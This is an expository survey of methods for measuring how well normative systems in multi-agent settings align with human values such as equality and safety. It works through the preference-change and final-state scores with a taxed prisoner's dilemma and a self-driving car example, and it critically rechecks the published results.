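# Measuring how well a set of norms promotes a set of human values

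## Norms, values and the states of the world

A multi-agent system is a group of agents (people, software programs or both) that act in a shared environment and affect one another. Whoever runs the system can usually write its rules, even without control over how the agents think. Since the late 2010s, several research groups have looked for ways to calculate how far a set of rules promotes values such as equality, fairness or safety. The resulting number is the rules' degree of alignment with the value.

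Suppose a country with no income tax introduces one of 20%. To measure numerically how far the tax promotes equality, one has to describe what the tax changes and decide what counts as equality. Both steps leave much room for choice.

### States, transitions and paths

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, describe the world as a labelled transition system, a standard model in computer science. It lists the states the world can be in (S), the actions that agents can take (A) and the transitions that lead from one state to another (T). Each transition (s, a, s′) means that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A state holds the facts the modeller has chosen to track. When there are many agents, they all share one state at a time, so Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, treat an action as the combination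 of everything the agents do at that moment.

Sierra and colleagues illustrate the effect of a norm with a salary. The state is a person's money x, and the action is receiving a salary w. Without a tax, the person ends up with x + w. Under the 20% tax, the same action leads to x + 0.8w. Someone with 500 in the bank and a salary of 2,000 moves to 2,500 in the untaxed country and to 2,100 in the taxed one. The normative world is the world under the norms, with the altered transitions and the states that agents can now reach.

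The two papers define this changed world slightly differently. Sierra and colleagues let norms create new transitions and new states, while Montes and Sierra let norms only remove transitions, leaving a subset of T. The salary diagram seems to contradict the subset definition, since its untaxed world has no transition ending at x + 0.8w. The conflict disappears if the unregulated world includes that transition from the start, as it does in the model society that Montes and Sierra use. Agents there can give each other money freely before any norm applies, so giving up a fifth of one's salary is already possible, and the tax rules out the alternatives. Under both definitions, the score depends only on the transitions that exist once the norm is in force.

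A path is a sequence of transitions in which each one starts where the previous one ended, and its last state is its outcome. One payday is a path of length one. Longer paths matter because a norm can look better or worse as its effects pile up. Take two workers who each start with 1,000, earn 1,000 and 3,000 a month, and spend nothing:

| Rules | After 1 month | Gap | Ratio | After 10 months | Gap | Ratio |
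|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 2,000 and 4,000 | 2,000 | 2.00 | 11,000 and 31,000 | 20,000 | 2.82 |
| 20% tax, revenue leaves the model | 1,800 and 3,400 | 1,600 | 1.89 | 9,000 and 25,000 | 16,000 | 2.78 |
| 20% tax, revenue shared equally | 2,200 and 3,800 | 1,600 | 1.73 | 13,000 and 29,000 | 16,000 | 2.23 |

The first two rows show that the tax helps if equality means a small gap in money, and that it helps ten times as much after ten months as after one. If equality means a small ratio between rich and poor, the tax makes a slight difference at first and hardly any later, because the equal savings that both workers started with make up less and less of their money. The third row keeps the tax rate and adds a rule about where the revenue goes, which leaves the gap as it was in the second row but lowers the ratio to 2.23.

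So "a 20% income tax" doesn't give enough detail to score. Scores apply to a normative system, which is a set of norms with all their parameters fixed. Here the parameters are the tax rate and the rule for spending the revenue. Even a fully specified system does not always determine the path, because, as Montes and Sierra point out, a transition depends on both the norms and how agents choose among the actions still open to them. If the better-paid worker reacts to the tax by working fewer hours, every figure in the table changes.

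Most models have too many paths to list. Two agents with two actions each have four joint actions at every step, which gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different sequences over ten steps. Both papers therefore use Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer draws paths at random, scores each one, and averages the scores to estimate the average over all paths. They also cap the length of the paths. When the scores lie between -1 and 1, the standard error of an average over 10,000 independently drawn paths is at most 0.01, and halving it takes four times as many paths. A larger sample reduces the random error in the estimate but doesn't correct a wrong assumption in the model, such as the assumption that the two workers keep their hours.

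### Which rules count as norms

The word "norm" has two established meanings in this field. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that spreads through a population until most agents follow it, without any authority imposing it. A prescription is an obligation, prohibition or permission, usually imposed by a designer or central authority. In *From conventions to prescriptions*, Conte and Castelfranchi (1999) found that AI researchers and rational choice theorists used "norm" to mean a convention, while philosophers of law used it to mean a prescription. They also proposed an explanation of how people go from noticing a regularity to believing in a norm.

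A convention's prevalence is weak evidence of whether it serves anybody's values. *Norm emergence in multiagent systems* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2019) mentions the payment of extortion money in places under Mafia control, which is a norm in the sense that most people there comply. The proposals for measuring alignment deal with prescriptions, so from here on "norm" means a prescription. Montes and Sierra give a practical reason for working with prescriptions instead of building values into each agent's reasoning. The host of an online platform often did not write the agents that meet there and cannot look inside them, but can still set the rules.

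A norm of this kind may be regimented, meaning that agents cannot break it because the system makes the forbidden action unavailable. An income tax comes close to this when the employer withholds it, since the worker never receives the gross salary. The alternative is to leave the forbidden action available, look for violations and punish those that are found. A worker who reports her own income can then evade the tax, keeping the full salary w if nobody checks and losing the tax and a fine if somebody does. This single action has two possible next states, so the model needs a probability for each. Suppose the salary is 2,000, the tax is 400 and the chance of detection is one in four. A worker who cares only about her average income will evade unless the fine, which is added to the tax, exceeds 1,200. The detection rate and the fine are therefore parameters of the normative system, like the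 tax rate.

Montes and Sierra suggest that regimentation is the extreme case of enforcement, where the probability of detection equals 1. That seems right only if detection also stops or reverses the violation. An agent who is caught every time but pays only a trivial fine can keep evading.

Some norms cannot be regimented. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre give the example of the duty to return library books within two weeks. Where a designer can choose regimentation, they note, people often assume that it makes a system more predictable but less flexible and efficient. Sanctions keep the flexibility, but a punishment that is too heavy leaves an agent who has already broken the norm with no reason to stop. Morris-Martin and colleagues report a more basic objection to regimentation from Bench-Capon and Modgil, who deny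 that a system works through norms at all if its agents have no choice but to comply.

Regimentation makes measurement easier because it removes the question of whether anyone obeys. Montes and Sierra say they assume it in their example to avoid modeling the agents' decisions. The resulting degree of alignment therefore describes a society of perfect compliance, and it applies to real taxpayers only as far as they comply.

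### What the proposals take from the psychology of values

Both papers base their account of values on the work of the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic human values has been widely used in cross-cultural research. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) lists six features that all values share, and Montes and Sierra rely on four of them. First, values are beliefs or concepts. Second, they hold across situations, which for Schwartz separates them from norms and attitudes, since those usually concern particular actions or objects. Third, they refer to desirable goals; the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives social equality, fairness and helpfulness as examples. Fourth, they serve as standards by which people judge actions, policies, other people and events.

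Because of the last two features, that a value sets a goal and supplies a standard, one can grade any state of the world by how close it comes to the goal. But on Schwartz's account people also use values to judge actions directly. Someone might object to a tax because it takes property without consent, whatever distribution of money results. Sierra and colleagues deal with such judgments by separately assuming consequentialism, the view that the worth of an action lies in its results. Readers who reject consequentialism can accept everything in Schwartz's list and still doubt that grades for states capture what a value demands.

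Schwartz describes values as beliefs tied to emotion. Montes and Sierra keep the belief but not the emotion, which plays no part in their calculations. The two features they leave out altogether are that people order their values by importance and that the relative importance of the values at stake guides people's actions. The ordering is needed again as soon as two values conflict, and a set of values with such an ordering or weighting is called a value system. Sierra and colleagues assume that every society has a value system and that individuals have their own, which may differ from their society's.

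Values are abstract, so nobody can compute a grade from a value's name alone. Montes and Sierra use equality to show the difficulty. In tax policy, equality can mean an effective redistribution of wealth, while between partners at home it might mean an even split of the chores. A couple with a joint bank account, where one partner does 14 hours of housework a week and the other 6, would be perfectly equal by a measure of wealth. A measure suited to the household would use the hours of housework. For instance, it could be 1 minus twice the difference in hours divided by the total, which gives 1 for an even split, -1 if one partner does everything, and 0.2 for this couple. This formula is useless for taxes because a model of the tax system does not include hours of housework.

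Grounding turns an abstract value into something measurable in one setting, called the value semantics. Montes and Sierra define this as a function from states to numbers between -1 and 1, where -1 marks a state strongly opposed to the value, 0 a neutral state and 1 a state that strongly promotes it. Grounding also involves choosing which facts are relevant to the value. In an example from Sierra and colleagues, someone who values equality between men and women should care whether both receive the same salaries and parental leave, but not whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000.

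Even in a fixed setting, a value can be measured in different ways, as the gap and the ratio in the table show. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, notes that economists have formalised income inequality alone in many ways, including the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index. Montes and Sierra let the system's designer choose the measure, and count this as an advantage because the agents then cannot develop their own meaning of the value. But a designer can also pick a convenient measure and get a high degree of alignment without doing much for the people who live under the norms.

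### Two routes from norms to values

This work takes the terms "promoting" and "demoting" values from value-based argumentation, which models disputes where the force of an argument depends on the value it serves. Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* gives the example of a debate in which one side wants higher taxes to promote equality and the other wants lower taxes to promote enterprise, while each accepts the other's claims about the effects. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* labels transitions between states by whether they promote (+), demote (–) or are neutral towards (=) each value.

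Proposals for scoring norms differ on where such labels come from. One approach derives the score from the outcomes or states that norms lead to. Sierra and colleagues replace the three labels with a number between -1 and 1 for how much better or worse the new state is than the old one, and average these changes over all the steps of the paths. Montes and Sierra instead grade the last state of each path and take the expected value. Scoring the income tax either way requires a model of the economy, a starting state, an assumption about how people behave and a value semantics for equality.

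The other approach starts from a link between a norm and a value that somebody has stated or judged. For example, a panel of economists might declare that an income tax supports equality to degree 0.6, and a promotion function would store that figure alongside those for other norms and values. Serramia and colleagues proposed methods of this kind in 2018 and 2020. Montes and Sierra call this view deontological, meaning that the link between norm and value does not depend on results, and they object that the method uses the figures without further justification. The objection has force, but "deontological" may be too strong a label, because the method would work the same way if the panel reached its 0.6 by thinking about consequences.

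The two approaches respond differently to error and to change. If the government stops sharing out the tax revenue and spends it on subsidies for the rich, a model that tracks the money will return a lower score for equality, but the panel's figure will stay at 0.6 until somebody revises it. Stated links, however, need no simulation, so they can be used for norms whose effects nobody knows how to model. A score computed from a bad model also rests on a judgement, made by whoever built the model, and that judgement is harder to spot.

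With either route, a designer who cares about several values gets one number per value for each option. An option is Pareto optimal when no other option is better in one respect and at least as good in all the others. For example, three tax systems might have degrees of alignment of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 for equality and of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5 for fairness. The third is not Pareto optimal, because the second is better for both values. The first and the second are both Pareto optimal, so to choose between them the designer has to decide how much fairness a gain in equality is worth.

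## Average preference change in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with taxes

Carles Sierra and four colleagues presented their method for scoring norms in May 2019 at RAIA, a Montreal workshop on responsible AI agents, and put the text online in 2021. Other researchers had long used functions that measure how far a norm promotes a value. According to Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, Sierra's group was among the few to define such a function mathematically.

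### From preferences to a score

A preference function, Prf, gives each change of state a score between -1 and 1 for a particular person and value. Prf(s, s′) is positive if the person, thinking only of that value, prefers the new state s′ to the old state s. Because the score depends on the person, two people who both care about equality can score the same change differently, so a norm can be aligned with equality for one and not for the other.

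Sierra and colleagues gather the facts relevant to a value into a set of properties, measure how far each of the two states satisfies them, and make Prf a function f of the two results. They leave both the measurement and f for later work, although the choice of f can greatly affect the score. Suppose women earn 80% of what men earn, and a new law raises this to 95%. The change scores 0.15 if f is the difference between the two figures, but 0.75 if f is the share of the remaining gap that the law closes.

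The degree of alignment of a norm n with a value v is the average preference change over all transitions of all paths in the normative world:

Algn(n, v) = (sum of Prf over every transition of every path) / (total number of transitions)

Because the formula averages over all transitions together, longer paths count for more. Suppose a norm allows only two paths, one with a single transition that scores 0.6 and one with three transitions that score -0.1 each. The degree of alignment is (0.6 - 0.3)/4, or 0.075. Averaging within each path first, and then over the two paths, would give 0.25.

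This difference disappears in the Monte Carlo version, which draws x paths of the same length l and divides the sum of their preference changes by x × l. The relative alignment of one norm to another is the first norm's degree of alignment minus the second's. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) reuses the normative world, the paths and relative alignment almost unchanged.

Sierra and colleagues weight every transition equally, as if all were equally likely. They admit this is false, since norms make some states easier to reach than others and agents don't choose their actions at random. Someone who knew the probabilities could use them as weights. Sierra and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to the distant future or, for people who prefer steady progress to large swings, accounting for how much the preference changes fluctuate.

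### Combining several values and several people

So far, each score concerns one person and one value. To score a norm for a whole group and a whole set of values, one can either combine each person's preferences across the values and then combine the people, or combine the people's preferences for each value and then combine the values. Sierra and colleagues draw this as a square diagram, with the individual preferences in one corner and the group's overall preference in the opposite corner. Both orders give the same result with simple averages, but may differ with other methods.

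For example, a block of flats replaces its security cameras with a night guard. Ana thinks the guard makes the building safer but finds him more intrusive than the cameras, while Ben thinks the opposite on both counts:

| | Security | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | -0.4 |
| Ben | -0.4 | 0.8 |

Simple averages give the change an overall score of 0.2, whether one averages the people or the values first. If Ana instead gives security three quarters of the weight and Ben gives privacy three quarters, each of them scores the change at 0.75 × 0.8 - 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5, so the group's score is also 0.5. But if one averages the people first, the group scores 0.2 on both security and privacy, and any weighting of the two gives 0.2. Averaging the people first loses the information that each person likes the change on the value that matters most to them.

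The order of aggregation can change even the sign of the result. If Ana and Ben each judge a change by the value with the lowest score, both get -0.4, and so does the group. If we instead average their scores for each value first and then take the lower average, the result is 0.2.

The proposal doesn't choose an aggregation method. Later work often uses a weighted sum. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses one with positive weights, so a good result for one value can make up for a poor result for another.

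### The game and the three taxes

Sierra and colleagues try out their definitions on the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gains more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both gain less if both defect than if both cooperate. The players repeat the game, and the state (x, y) gives the first and second players' total gains.

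They compare three norms. The first is no tax. The second is an incremental tax, which takes nothing from a gain of 3, 3 from a gain of 6, and 5 from a gain of 9. The last is a tax of one third on every gain. The revenue leaves the game. After tax, one round pays the first and second player as follows:

| Moves | No tax | Incremental tax | One-third tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
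| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 6 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 9, 0 | 4, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

The simplest of their measures defines inequality as the gap between the two totals divided by the larger total, and scores a transition by how much inequality falls. Take a game in which both players cooperate in the first round, and in the second round the first player cooperates again but the second defects:

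| | After round 1 | After round 2 | Inequality after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 6, 6 | 6, 15 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| Incremental tax | 3, 3 | 3, 7 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| One-third tax | 4, 4 | 4, 10 | 6/10 = 0.60 |

Inequality is 0 after the first round under all three norms, so the second round scores -0.57 under the incremental tax and -0.60 under the other two norms. The averages over the two rounds are -0.286 and -0.30. On this path, the relative alignment of the incremental tax to no tax is about 0.014, and that of the one-third tax to no tax is exactly 0.

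The one-third tax makes no difference because it multiplies both totals by two thirds, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged. The same is true of any proportional tax on any path that starts from (0, 0). If the players had untaxed savings, the ratio would change, which is why the 20% income tax on two workers with equal savings slightly reduced the ratio between them.

At (0, 0) the measure divides zero by zero, so we have to choose its value there. The natural choice is to treat two players with nothing as equal, and Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, also describe this starting point as perfect equality. But then no norm can get a positive score in this game. The intermediate values cancel, so the changes along a path add up to the inequality at the start minus the inequality at the end. Since the inequality at the start is 0, the result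 can be at most 0.

Sierra and colleagues read a negative number as misalignment, so the incremental tax counts as misaligned with equality even when it does better than the alternatives. Setting inequality at (0, 0) to 1 instead would raise every score over ten rounds by 0.1, enough to make most of them positive. Relative alignment would stay the same, so it is the safer number to report here.

### Four readings of equality

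People disagree about what equality means and how much they care about it, so Sierra and colleagues score the game with four formulas, all from the first player's point of view. In the table, I and I′ stand for inequality before and after the round, x and x′ for the first player's total, and y and y′ for the second player's. The short names are added here.

| Short name | Verbal description | Formula |
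|---|---|---|
| Plain equality | More equality is better | I - I′ |
| Conditional equality | More equality is better, but only if my gain is not lower | (1 - I′) × (x′ - x)/x′ |
| Conditional gain | More gain for me is better, but only if equality is not lower | (x′ - x)/2x′ - (y′ - y)/2y′ |
| Plain gain | More gain for me is better, whatever happens to equality | (x′ - x)/x′ |

The last of these is hardly a reading of equality at all, and works better as a comparison case. The two conditional formulas have a different problem, which comes out when one applies all four to single rounds of the untaxed game:

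| Transition | Plain equality | Conditional equality | Conditional gain | Plain gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) to (12, 12) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (6, 6) to (15, 6) | -0.6 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| (6, 6) to (6, 15) | -0.6 | 0 | -0.3 | 0 |
| (15, 6) to (15, 15) | 0.6 | 0 | -0.3 | 0 |

Conditional gain should reward the first player's gains only when equality doesn't fall. But the move from (6, 6) to (15, 6) scores +0.3, and it raises inequality from 0 to 0.6. When both players double their money, the first player gains and equality stays perfect, but the score is 0. When the second player catches up from 6 to 15 while the first stays at 15, the score is -0.3. The formula subtracts the second player's proportional growth from the first's, so it rewards getting ahead of the other player. A person with these preferences is better described as competitive than as a moderate supporter of equality.

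Conditional equality doesn't match its description either. It gives +0.24 to the move from (6, 6) to (15, 6), which reduces equality, and 0 to the last move in the table, which restores equality without any loss to the first player. The formula multiplies the equality of the new state by the first player's growth, so any round in which the first player gains nothing scores 0, however much more equal the players become.

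A simple formula that does fit the verbal description of conditional gain is (x′ - x)/x′ when inequality stays the same or falls, and 0 otherwise. The four moves in the table would then score 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.

A subtler defect of plain gain is that its average can stay the same under a tax of one third, so it is not much use for comparing taxes. Suppose a player starts with nothing, gains something in every round, and the moves are random. Since no round differs from any other, after k rounds the latest one has on average supplied 1/k of his total. His expected score over ten rounds is therefore (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10)/10, or 0.293. The score is the same whether he gains 6 or 9 a round or, after tax, 4 or 6. If some rounds pay him nothing, the score is lower, but by the same amount under all three norms, because none of the taxes turns a gain into zero.

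### Which tax comes out best

For the main experiment, Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds each. They did not model strategy, and let the players choose at random from the actions available to them. In most of the runs one player could choose freely while the other always made the same move. They published the order of the three norms in each case, but not the scores, and they did not state how small a difference counts as a tie. A misprint in the paper garbles one entry, which the keynote slides of Sierra (2020), in *Responsible Autonomy*, give in full. In this table, ">" means better aligned and "=" means tied:

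| Fixed player | Plain equality | Conditional equality | Conditional gain | Plain gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First always cooperates | incremental > none = one-third | all tied | all tied | none > one-third > incremental |
| First always defects | incremental > none = one-third | all tied | all tied | none = incremental > one-third |
| Second always cooperates | incremental > none = one-third | all tied | all tied | all tied |
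| Second always defects | incremental > none = one-third | incremental > none = one-third | incremental > none = one-third | none = incremental > one-third |

When both players choose freely, all three norms tie on every reading.

Sierra and colleagues conclude that strong supporters of equality should prefer the incremental tax whatever the players do. Moderate supporters, whom they identify with the two conditional formulas, have no preferred tax unless the second player always defects and so gets more than the first. If both players act at random, the society is egalitarian, so no tax can improve it.

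The game is small enough to check much of this without a simulation. Suppose the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates in m of the ten rounds. Without a tax, they end up with 6m and 90 - 3m. One can work out the inequality for each m from 0 to 10 and weight it by the probability of m cooperative moves in ten fair coin tosses. The same method, with more cases to count, works for the other kinds of play. Starting from (0, 0), the average inequality after ten rounds is:

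| Play | No tax or one-third tax | Incremental tax |
|---|---|---|
| One player always cooperates, the other is random | 0.590 | 0.564 |
| One player always defects, the other is random | 0.730 | 0.564 |
| Both are random | 0.279 | 0.234 |

The degree of alignment under plain equality is minus one tenth of these figures. The incremental tax has the same value, 0.564, in two rows because with this tax each player receives 3 whether both cooperate or both defect.

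In the first two rows, the order for plain equality matches the published one in all four cases with a fixed player, but the advantage is small. On a scale from -1 to 1, the relative alignment of the incremental tax to no tax is 0.0026 if one player always cooperates and about 0.017 if one always defects. With 20,000 games, the random error in each score is about 0.0001, so the simulation could detect even the smaller difference.

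The last row contradicts the published tie. When both players choose at random, they gain the same amount on average, but only about 18% of ten-round games end equally. In all the others, the incremental tax leaves less inequality than no tax does, provided the players made the same move in at least one round. The incremental tax's relative alignment is 0.0045, larger than the 0.0026 that was enough for first place when one player always cooperated. So if the players started from (0, 0) and the program used the formula in the paper, neither sampling error nor a generous definition of a tie can explain the published tie.

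Plain gain has a similar problem. If the first player always cooperates, he gets 6 or nothing without a tax, 4 or nothing under the one-third tax, and 3 or nothing under the incremental tax. Each norm only rescales his gains, so all three should tie on every path, but the published order follows the amounts, 6, 4 and 3. A starting balance could produce this order and would also avoid the division by zero. If he starts with 1, a first gain of 6 scores 6/7, a gain of 4 scores 4/5, and a gain of 3 scores 3/4.

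But a starting balance that both players share can't explain the results on conditional gain, because swapping the players reverses the sign of that formula. If the incremental tax beats the others when the second player always defects, it must lose to them by the same margin when the first player always defects, but the paper reports a tie in that case. One can't tell where the discrepancy comes from without the scores or the code. The results for plain equality with one fixed player are sound, but it would be unwise to rely on the orderings for the two gain formulas.

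Random play is also a strong assumption. Defecting pays more than cooperating under all three norms, so two players who cared only about money would defect in every round. They would stay equal, so every norm would score 0 on plain equality.

In their 2020 paper, Montes and Sierra kept the game and the averaging but replaced the formulas, partly to make the results less sensitive to the exact payoffs. Their score for equality uses the Gini index and depends only on the new state. For two players, it is 1 minus twice the gap between their totals divided by the sum of the totals, so the state (6, 15) scores 1 - 18/21, or 0.14. The formula never divides by zero, because the two players together receive at least 6 in every round. However, a proportional tax still doesn't raise the score, since this formula too depends only on the ratio between the totals.

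### Questions the proposal left open

Sierra and colleagues leave some definitions incomplete. They do not settle which functions should aggregate the values of a society's members into the values of the society, how to measure the degree to which a state satisfies a property, or how to turn two such degrees into a preference. They also leave open how much the assumption of equally likely transitions affects the results.

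They then use their definitions to state three optimisation problems. One is to find the subset of a given set of norms that has the best alignment for a group. Scoring each norm separately isn't enough to solve it, because norms interact, as the income tax and the rule for sharing out its revenue did. A set of n candidate norms has 2ⁿ subsets, so twenty norms give more than a million. Montes and Sierra later took up this problem for norms with adjustable parameters.

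Another problem is to find the group of agents best aligned with a fixed set of norms. If a group's preferences are the simple average of its members' preferences, this is trivial: the most satisfied agent alone is an optimal group, because no group can score higher than its most satisfied member. The problem is interesting only with a further condition, such as a minimum group size.

The remaining problem is to find the aggregation function that gives the highest alignment. A function that ignores everyone's preferences and always returns 1 would solve the problem as stated, so one would first have to specify which functions combine people's views fairly, which the definition of alignment does not do.

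## Measuring change or level in a self-driving car example

In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Fazl Barez and Philip Torr restate the average-change score for a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions and the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on earlier history. Usually every transition also carries a reward, which the agent tries to collect. Barez and Torr replace the reward with a preference between -1 and 1 for each change of state. They use these preferences to evaluate the norms, and no agent pursues them.

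### The car and its two norms

Their example is a car that can be in one of three states, Safe, Unsafe or Accident, and can drive slowly or fast. They list three transitions:

| From | Action | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Drive slow | Safe | 0.9 |
| Safe | Drive fast | Unsafe | 0.8 |
| Unsafe | Drive fast | Accident | 0.6 |

Barez and Torr compare the norms "always drive slow" and "drive fast when safe" for the value of safety. Under the slow norm the car stays in Safe, so nothing changes and the score is 0. Under the fast norm it can go from Safe to Unsafe, a change of -0.2, and from there to Accident, a change of -0.4. They mention four possible paths, report an average of about -0.22, and conclude that the slow norm is better aligned with safety.

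Few people would dispute the conclusion, but nobody can check the number. The one path they describe averages -0.3, and they do not list the other three. A natural guess is that the car drives fast for two steps, and that each step either takes it to the next worse state or leaves it where it is. That gives exactly four paths:

| Path | Average change | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe, Safe | 0 | 0.04 |
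| Safe, Safe, Unsafe | -0.1 | 0.16 |
| Safe, Unsafe, Unsafe | -0.1 | 0.32 |
| Safe, Unsafe, Accident | -0.3 | 0.48 |

Their plain average is -0.125, far from -0.22. Averaging paths of different lengths can come closer. For example, Safe–Safe, Safe–Unsafe, Unsafe–Accident and Safe–Unsafe–Accident average -0.225, but so do other sets of four paths, and the paper gives no reason to choose one set over another.

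The probabilities in the example do not affect the score, because the formula gives every path the same weight. Suppose better brakes cut the chance of going from Unsafe to Accident from 0.6 to 0.06. The plain average of the four paths stays at -0.125, but with each path weighted by its probability, the score improves from -0.192 to -0.106. The slow norm's perfect 0 also depends on leaving the probabilities out. Slow driving keeps the car in Safe nine times out of ten, so one time in ten it must lead to Unsafe or to an accident. If it leads to Unsafe, the expected change in the first step is -0.02.

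Two slips in the paper make the example harder to follow. The path to the accident requires driving fast in Unsafe, which "drive fast when safe" does not allow. Also, according to one passage, a positive preference favours the earlier state, which is the reverse of what the example assumes. Under that reading, fast driving would score higher on safety.

Barez and Torr say they simplify by assuming that all paths are equally likely and that each action has only one possible result. They also say that preferences may not be additive. The formalism cannot express uncertainty about people's preferences, and the choice between a utilitarian and an egalitarian way of combining them could change the result. Barez and Torr had not tested the formalism on real data, and suggest starting with survey data on European values.

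### What a score of zero means

The slow norm scores 0 because the car starts in a good state and stays there. Suppose the car instead starts in Unsafe, with bald tyres on an icy road, and some norm keeps it there. This norm also scores 0 because nothing changes.

A score for the level, by contrast, grades the states themselves. If Safe is graded 0.3, Unsafe 0.1 and Accident -0.3, a car that stays in Safe scores 0.3 and one that stays in Unsafe scores 0.1. These grades reproduce the changes of -0.2 and -0.4 in the example. Grades of 1, 0.8 and 0.4 do too, although under them even an accident counts as mildly good for safety. The changes therefore determine the differences between the grades but not the zero point.

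So the sign of a change score is a poor test of alignment here too. If only positive scores count as alignment, a norm that slightly improves a terrible state counts as aligned, but one that preserves an excellent state does not.

### Why the middle of the path drops out

If the preference is a difference between grades, a comparison of two norms from the same start comes down to their final states. Write u(s) for the grade of state s, and let Prf(s, s′) = u(s′) - u(s). Along a path from s₀ to s₃, the changes add up to

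[u(s₁) - u(s₀)] + [u(s₂) - u(s₁)] + [u(s₃) - u(s₂)] = u(s₃) - u(s₀)

The grades of the middle states cancel in this telescoping sum, as they did for plain equality in the prisoner's dilemma. The average change over a path of l steps is therefore the grade of the last state minus the grade of the first, divided by l. On the path from Safe to Accident this is (-0.3 - 0.3)/2 = -0.3, as before.

If all paths start in the same state and have the same length, calculating the average change involves subtracting the same number and dividing by the same number for every norm. The average change therefore ranks norms in the same order as the average grade of their final states. This also holds if the starting state is random, as long as its probabilities are the same under every norm.

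*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that a designer can add rewards of this form as hints in reinforcement learning without changing which behaviour is best. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares these rewards to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed to move an object depends only on where it starts and ends.

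That guarantee holds for endless tasks in which later rewards count for less and less, because the grade of the final state then drops out of the sum. In a task of finite length, the final grade remains and can change which behaviour is best, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains. A common remedy is to set the final grade to zero, but that would destroy the measurement here, because the final grade is the only part of the sum that depends on the norm.

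In the later paper *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) scored only the final state instead of averaging changes, because they hold that the eventual outcome is what matters. They call this a slight departure from the original proposal. Because the sum telescopes, the departure is slight when preferences are differences between grades. The ranking of norms stays the same, and the gap between two norms grows by a factor of l. For instance, the incremental tax's lead of 0.0026 in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma becomes 0.026.

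### When the two scores disagree

Some preferences are not differences between grades. Two players who each have 3 in the untaxed prisoner's dilemma can both reach 12 in two moves. They pass through 6 if they defect together and then cooperate, or through 9 if they cooperate first and then defect. The plain-gain formula of Sierra and colleagues, which divides each gain by the new total, adds up to 1.00 on the route through 6 and 0.92 on the route through 9, even though only the order of the moves differs.

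Jenner and colleagues call such a pair of two-step paths with the same start and end a diamond. If the totals differ on even one diamond, no grading of states can produce the preference. Jenner and colleagues also prove a converse for discounted rewards. If any two transitions out of the same state can be extended to form a diamond, and the totals agree on every diamond, then the rewards come from a grading.

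Path length causes disagreement even when the preference is a difference between grades. A car that goes from Safe to Unsafe to Accident in two steps scores -0.6/2 = -0.3. If the simulation runs for eight more steps while the wreck stays where it is, the same crash scores -0.6/10 = -0.06, which is better than the -0.2 of a one-step drive that ends in Unsafe without a crash. The problem arises naturally if an accident ends the drive, because dangerous norms then produce shorter paths than careful ones.

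With paths of unequal length, the pooled average of Sierra and colleagues also differs from an average taken path by path. Barez and Torr average each path first in their formula, although they describe the result in words as an average over all transitions. This change can reverse a ranking. Suppose that one norm leads to two drives, a crash in a single step with a change of -0.6 and a drive of three steps with no change. Under a rival norm, both drives consist of one step from Safe to Unsafe:

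| Norm | All transitions pooled | Each path averaged first |
|---|---|---|
| One crash, one uneventful drive | -0.6/4 = -0.15 | (-0.6 + 0)/2 = -0.30 |
| Two drives that end in Unsafe | -0.4/2 = -0.20 | (-0.2 - 0.2)/2 = -0.20 |

The norm with the crash scores better when we pool the transitions and worse when we average each path first. Pooling resembles counting accidents per kilometre, so a long safe drive can offset a short fatal one. Averaging by path gives every drive the same weight.

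People's standards may also change along a path, which Barez and Torr say their formalism cannot yet handle. The sum can still telescope when grades depend on time, a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates. The sum then equals the final state's grade by the final standard minus the first state's grade by the original standard. If the public becomes stricter and lowers the grade of Unsafe from 0.1 to -0.1, the sum for a car that stays in Unsafe throughout is -0.2, which reflects only the change in standards.

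### Scoring the whole path

The average change and the final state can also agree while both missing harm that happened along the way. If the example included a repair that returned a car from Accident to Safe, the changes along Safe, Unsafe, Accident, Safe would be -0.2, -0.4 and 0.6. These add up to 0, so the car would get the same two scores as one that never left Safe, even if someone was hurt in the accident.

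In their 2022 paper, Montes and Sierra mention the option of grading every state on the path and then taking the average or the minimum. For five drives of three steps, with the average and the minimum taken over the states after the start, the scores are:

| Drive | Average change | Final state | Average state | Worst state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe, Safe, Safe | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
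| Safe, Unsafe, Accident, Safe | 0 | 0.3 | 0.03 | -0.3 |
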